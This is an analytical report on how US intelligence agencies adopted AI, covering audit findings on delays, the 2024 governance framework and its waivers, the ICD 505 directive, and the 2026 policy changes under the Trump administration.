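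Old computer systems added to the problems. Treasury had to finish moving to a secure cloud service and reconfigure its applications before it could run AI. Energy's plan for modernising its network did not account for AI. The FBI and the DEA work across three levels of classification, and FBI staff said moving data and AI tools between levels was complicated and needed extra money.

The FBI also had trouble identifying AI in commercial software, because vendors can build AI into a product without telling the buyer and few supply a full list of a program's components. As a result, staff could be using AI that had never gone through the bureau's checks.

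Missing guidance delayed internal policies at Treasury and Energy. At the FBI, changing rules delayed reviews of proposed AI uses. Its ethics council approved 20 uses between January 2022 and July 2024, taking an average of 40 days each. In 2024 the bureau paused all but urgent reviews because the White House had issued new rules and the bureau expected more in a presidential memorandum on AI. By July, the council had approved only one use that year, and 17 proposals had been waiting an average of 173 days, the longest for 302.

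These figures cover the whole bureau, including its police work, and the auditors did not fully review the council's process. But they are among the few published measurements of how long an element took to approve AI. The two complaints about guidance could both be true, since an official who expects new rules soon has reason to put off writing a policy and approving a system.

Much of this evidence comes from interviews with people who had an interest in blaming budgets or ODNI. The elements clearly caused some of the delay themselves. Treasury's acting chief information officer thought he was drafting only part of the report to Congress, and said he learned he was responsible for all of it on the day it was due. Treasury's auditors blamed a lack of written procedures, which an office can fix without money from Congress or a policy from the DNI.

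### A milder verdict on ODNI

The Intelligence Community Inspector General's audit of ODNI (AUD-2023-006), finished in December 2024, was much more favourable. It found that parts of ODNI were developing, acquiring, adopting or maintaining AI, and that ODNI was coordinating with the elements in various ways and "continuing to implement" Title LXVII, though it faced "some barriers" to faster adoption. Because of that progress, the auditors made no recommendations. The details are in a classified annex.

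The accounts differ more on how serious the delay was than on the facts. An office that is still implementing a law may have finished very little of it, and the same inspector general's staff had confirmed to Justice's auditors that ODNI had not acted on nine provisions. ODNI did act in late 2024. After Energy's auditors had finished their fieldwork, a department official told them that the DNI had circulated a draft AI policy and asked the elements for information on several overdue items.

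The decision to make no recommendations is harder to understand, because several of ODNI's deadlines had passed in 2023 and its delays were holding up other departments. Inspectors general track recommendations until an agency has acted on them, so this audit gave ODNI's inspector general nothing to track, even though ODNI had the most overdue work. The classified annex may explain the decision. The semiannual report also credits the audit with policy updates and better compliance with federal guidelines, but gives no examples.

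### The largest agencies and the follow-up

The detailed public audits cover a narrow part of the community. Treasury's intelligence office is small, the DEA's is the smallest in the community, and the FBI combines intelligence with law enforcement. Energy's auditors excluded AI that other intelligence agencies pay the department's national laboratories to develop, which may well be the more advanced work. No comparable findings are public for the CIA, the NSA, the NGA or the NRO, or from a joint evaluation of AI in signals intelligence by the Pentagon and NSA inspectors general. Those four agencies have far more data and technical staff than the audited ones, so their progress could look very different, though they would have been waiting for the same ODNI policies.

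Managers at Energy, Justice and Treasury accepted every recommendation. Energy promised to send its overdue report to Congress before 28 February 2025, and Treasury expected to have written procedures by the end of March. The FBI planned to issue its policy on flexible contracting by the end of fiscal 2025. Justice's auditors listed all five of their recommendations as "resolved", which means that the agency has agreed to act. They close a recommendation only when they receive proof that it has done so. The published audits don't show whether the agencies kept these commitments.

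### The fiscal 2026 act

The ODNI audit made no recommendations, but staff of the House and Senate intelligence committees received a briefing on it, as Title LXVII required. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) credits this engagement with Congress for several AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 intelligence authorization act, which became law in December 2025. This is the office's own account of its influence, but the briefing makes it plausible.

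Section 6602 of the act covers chief AI officers, the sharing and reuse of AI systems, ways to track how well AI systems perform, and standards for testing them. The last three were already goals of the AIM strategy almost seven years earlier.

These provisions address the complaints about missing guidance more directly than those about money, staff and old networks. Even the guidance may come late. In Title LXVII, Congress set a June 2023 deadline for guidelines on the list of promising projects, but the Energy Department's auditors did not expect them until 2025.

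Further audits would help show whether the new law is working better. As of March 2026, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community had 12 projects under way and described none of them as an audit of AI. If enacted, the Senate and House intelligence bills for fiscal 2027 could change the elements' duties again.

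## Later strategies, the 2024 presidential memorandum and reported use

The guidance that auditors found missing in 2024 arrived in stages. ODNI had published a data strategy in 2023. President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024, and the DNI signed the community's first directive on AI in January 2025. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and told the agencies to write new rules.

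### The data strategy

ODNI's *IC Data Strategy 2023–2025* listed actions for all 18 elements to make their data easier to find, exchange and use with AI. Government Executive (2023) summarised its four aims as better data management, data that both people and AI could use, direct work with companies and universities, and intelligence officers who understand data. Elements would have to plan how to move, use, share and eventually dispose of any data they collected or bought. Software would prepare and label new datasets so that absorbing them took minutes instead of days.

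Much of this repeats AIM's first objective, on data and computing. ODNI also admitted in the strategy that the community was not fielding data, analytics and AI tools "at the pace and scale required" (quoted in MeriTalk's *New intel data strategy echoes AI first approach*). ODNI had little reason to understate its own progress, so this is fairly strong evidence that adoption was still too slow four years after AIM.

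Lori Wade, the community's chief data officer, told Federal News Network that the 11-page data strategy focused on near-term goals, and the council of chief data officers was due to review second-quarter results under a one-year action plan. ODNI's *ICD 504*, a directive on data management, also required every element to name a chief data officer. But the work took longer than planned. According to GovWin's *ODNI Issues Inaugural IT Roadmap for the IC*, ODNI scheduled guidance and tools for end-to-end data management for fiscal 2026, when the strategy's period was ending.

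### What the 2024 memorandum ordered

Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. AIM's drafters had wanted the elements to buy narrow, single-task systems. Large language models had since changed the market, and the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) anticipated that shared, general-purpose systems might replace many specialised tools. It therefore gave ODNI and the Pentagon a series of joint tasks on buying and sharing AI. Its main deadlines for the intelligence community were:

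| Task | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Form a working group on buying AI | Pentagon and ODNI | 23 November 2024 |
| Form a coordination group of chief AI officers | ODNI and Pentagon as co-chairs | 8 December 2024 |
| Review intelligence priorities to cover foreign threats to US AI | National Security Council staff and ODNI | 22 January 2025 |
| Identify AI training for staff | Each element | 21 February 2025 |
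| List the likeliest ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain | ODNI | 22 April 2025 |
| Issue guidance on AI governance and risk | ODNI for all 18 elements | 22 April 2025 |
| Recommend changes to procurement rules | The working group | 22 May 2025 |
| Report to the president on all tasks, then yearly | ODNI | 21 July 2025 |
| Report on combining AI efforts, then yearly | The coordination group | 24 October 2025 |

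The CIA, the NSA, the NGA and the Defense Intelligence Agency each had to write its own account, which ODNI would attach in full to its report to the president. These accounts would have given the White House information about the large agencies that is missing from the public audits.

ODNI issued its directive on AI three months before the governance guidance was due, although the directive left much of the detail for later. The reports went to the president, and the memorandum did not require the White House to publish them, so outsiders have little way to check whether ODNI met its other deadlines.

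### One use under the governance framework

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), released with the memorandum, covered AI in national security systems, roughly the government computer systems that handle classified information or serve military and intelligence purposes. It excluded most basic research and the testing of products an agency was only considering buying.

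Suppose an intelligence agency wanted a model to search travel records and intercepted messages for possible terrorists, to help officials decide whom to put on a watchlist. The agency would first check the model against nine prohibited uses. It could not use AI to target people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, so a model that flagged people just for attending a protest would fail. It also could not use AI to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, remove humans from critical steps in nuclear weapons decisions, or circulate intelligence analysis based only on AI output without warning the reader. A model that looked for contact with known plotters would probably pass.

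The agency would then decide whether the use was high-impact, meaning that the AI's output would be a principal basis for a decision that could seriously affect national security, rights or safety. The watchlist model would clearly qualify, because the framework presumed that AI was high-impact if it significantly influenced whether officials classified someone as a suspected terrorist and so affected that person's liberty, job or entry to the country.

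High-impact uses had to pass a set of minimum checks, which agencies had until 22 April 2025 to put in place. The agency would:

- write down the model's purpose, benefits and risks, and explain why AI suited the task better than the alternatives;
- assess where the data came from and whether it covered the situations the model would meet;
- test the model in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it;
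- look for significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups;
- train operators to avoid relying too heavily on the model, and make named people accountable for decisions;
- keep monitoring the model after deployment.

The agency was not supposed to use the model unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. The framework told agencies to notify federal employees when AI had informed an adverse decision about their jobs, but its minimum checks included no similar notice for the public, so a traveller whom the model flagged might not find out.

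An agency that could not complete a check could ask its chief AI officer for a waiver. The officer had to determine in writing that the check would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to the president's national security adviser within three days.

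Every agency also had to send the adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact AI uses, including those under waivers. By late December 2024, each agency had to have a chief AI officer and an AI governance board of senior officials from areas such as law, privacy, budgets and cybersecurity. The chief AI officer or their chosen delegate would chair the board.

### Too weak or too slow?

In 2021 Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union asked for civil rights protections before intelligence agencies deployed AI widely. The framework provided some, but it has three weaknesses on civil liberties.

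The first is secrecy. The inventories went to the White House, and the public was promised little more than a yearly count of waivers, any categories that departments added to the lists, and whatever privacy officers could release. A detailed list of uses could show adversaries what an agency can detect, which justifies withholding how the watchlist model works but is a weaker reason for withholding the number of high-impact systems an agency runs.

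Waivers raise a related concern because "unacceptable impediment" is a broad phrase, and the official who interpreted it was also responsible for promoting AI. Breaking Defense (2024) noted that waivers had to be in writing, come directly from the chief AI officer and be reviewed at least once a year. These safeguards would discourage casual exemptions but would be less effective against an exemption that an agency's leaders wanted and renewed every year.

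Finally, agencies would oversee their own compliance. An agency's chief AI officer could serve as the "independent" evaluator, and no outside body had to approve a system. The framework also gave no one a right to enforce it in court. Its defenders can reply that privacy officers and inspectors general have their own legal powers, and that few outsiders hold the clearances to examine a classified model. But inspectors general audited the agencies' AI work in 2024 because Congress had ordered them to, and such audits depend on Congress continuing to require them.

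Other critics thought the rules would slow adoption, and Trump's later memorandum blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The FBI's backlog of AI proposals in 2024 offers some support for this view, although the framework did not yet exist and the bureau had paused most reviews because it expected new rules. Energy's and Treasury's intelligence offices were also waiting for guidance. The framework's heaviest requirements applied only to high-impact uses, so a translation tool would usually have faced few of them. Evidence from before 2025 suggests uncertainty about the rules caused more delay than the rules themselves, but there is no comparable evidence on how long the framework's own checks took.

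### The community's first AI directive

By May 2024 ODNI was drafting a directive on AI that would set minimum standards for all 18 elements, The Washington Times (2024) reported. In August John Beieler, the community's chief AI officer, told the newspaper that the directive was still unfinished. Michaela Mesquite, who then led the AIM group, told Brandi Vincent of DefenseScoop that ODNI's policy team wrote such documents in its own "black box", while her group contributed expertise and ideas. That contribution is the clearest link between the AIM organisation and a binding rule.

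Avril Haines signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration and 26 days after Congress's deadline for minimum guidelines on AI models. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires each element to:

- name a chief AI officer, who sits on a council chaired by the community's chief AI officer;
- enter its AI models in a shared registry;
- audit its AI periodically and test for unexpected changes in performance;
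- give at least 30 days' notice of expected changes to its AI that could seriously disrupt another element's work;
- tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it.

Staff remain responsible for conclusions they reach with AI, and they must be able to reject its recommendations.

Several of these duties match what Congress had asked for in section 7513, including warnings to other agencies and tests for changes in performance. The registry revives AIM's promise to treat models as assets of the whole community. However, an analyst who finds another agency's model in the registry still has no right to use it.

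The classification rule may further limit sharing. If a model could plausibly reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that data. A harmless summary from a model trained on top-secret intercepts could therefore be classified top secret, unless existing classification guidance justified a lower marking.

The directive gave ODNI a chief AI officer who could issue common standards, which is close to what the 2021 commission wanted. But the elements could still grant their own waivers and only had to report them to ODNI within three days. Haines left important parts for later and set no deadline for most of them, including a risk management framework for the whole community, guidance on data about Americans, and standards for documenting training data. ODNI already had interim guidance on models trained by outside companies,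 which it disclosed in November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance*.

### Changes under the second Trump administration

Trump left Biden's memorandum in force for more than 16 months. ODNI amended the AI directive to reflect his orders against diversity programmes but kept its references to the memorandum and the governance framework. OMB, the White House budget office, replaced the civilian counterpart to the framework's rules.

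In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0. ODNI was losing staff while it still had to write most of the standards that the AI directive had promised the elements.

*DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026), an ODNI release from March 2026, describes a year of technology reforms. ODNI had set up a shared repository of security approvals for hardware and software and issued policies to help agencies accept one another's approvals. Those steps address the 2021 commission's complaint that agencies reviewed the same software twice, although the release has no figures on how much time they saved.

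The release was less definite about AI, stating that ODNI "is developing" the policy framework, governance and standards needed to speed up adoption "for cybersecurity and other critical technology". Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) described this as a framework for the spy agencies generally. Either way, ODNI was still writing basic AI policy 14 months after Haines signed the directive.

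Trump signed a replacement for Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the governance framework. It told the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and OMB to issue a new governance policy within 90 days, by 3 September. The DNI and other officials had until 3 October to:

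- update procurement so that agencies could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies;
- start joint exchanges of AI data and models;
- introduce a training curriculum;
- write a strategy for managing AI risk;
- submit standard methods for testing AI.

It is unclear how many of these tasks officials finished on time. AIM had promised in 2019 that elements would share data and models. Seven years later, the president ordered officials to "initiate" such exchanges, which suggests that they had not become routine.

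Reactions to the new memorandum differed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called it a shift from "cautious governance first" to speed first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations were more favourable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change" but doubted that the administration would respect the limits it had written down.

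Horowitz is right about the aims, since both presidents wanted faster purchasing, shared systems, testing and human accountability. The oversight mechanisms changed much more. Trump's text prohibits using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, but it has no list of high-impact uses, no minimum checks for them and no yearly inventory. The new governance policy could restore some of these. Chief AI officers remain regardless because Congress requires them, most recently in the fiscal 2026 act, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025).

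Trump's rescission of Biden's memorandum did not clearly cancel the AI directive, because the directive rests partly on statute. But it tells elements to follow the risk practices in Biden's memorandum and framework, which are no longer in force. An agency planning the watchlist model in the summer of 2026 could have argued either that those checks still applied through the directive or that they had lapsed. Trump ordered agencies to update their policies once the new guidance came out, which should eventually settle the question.

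### The DNI's wider role

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as DNI, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Duster's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) says the force's job is to coordinate the government's engagement with AI. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026).

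DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that these are mostly questions of domestic technology and economic policy. The task force is therefore not a successor to AIM. It may still affect the intelligence community's own adoption of AI, since a DNI with the president's backing on AI should find it easier to persuade cabinet departments to share models, but Clayton will also have less time for that work.

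### What agencies say they use

The most recent official account of AI-related work across the community is about cybersecurity. In March 2026 ODNI said it had expanded automated threat hunting, the search for intruders already inside a network, and that this had "dramatically" improved the speed and effectiveness of detection and response. It did not publish the number of intrusions found, how long detection and response took before and after the expansion, or how much of the automation used AI.

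The CIA is bringing in AI assistants to help officers sort through secret material, according to Hoodline's *CIA taps AI office mates to help spies sift secrets faster* (2026), which draws partly on other outlets' reporting. The agency has also revised its purchasing process to move commercial tools onto classified systems sooner and avoid depending on one supplier. The CIA follows its own AI strategy. Its chief AI officer, Lakshmi Raman, described a new fourth part of that strategy in GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*, which covers direct support for core missions such as analysis and covert action.

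Major General Robert Kinney of the Defense Intelligence Agency gave a more cautious account in late 2025 or 2026. He said that his agency and the wider government were "in the very early stages" of truly mature AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW CDAO agencies enter top of the third inning on AI's value*. Defence officials did report early gains in combining data and in generative AI. Kinney said that agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, would first need more work on testing and continuous monitoring.

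Statements like these are reasonable evidence that a tool or programme exists, because an official who invented one would risk embarrassment before colleagues and Congress. They are poor evidence that it works well, because agencies choose which successes to announce and outsiders cannot check a word like "dramatically" without figures from before and after. Kinney's remark deserves more weight than the others because officials seldom gain by saying that their own agency's progress is at an early stage.

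None of these uses can be traced to AIM. ODNI credited the threat hunting to its own modernisation drive, in support of Trump's cyber strategy, and the CIA has its own plan. AIM may have helped indirectly, through shared computing or staff who spent time at its innovation hub, but no agency has published evidence of that.
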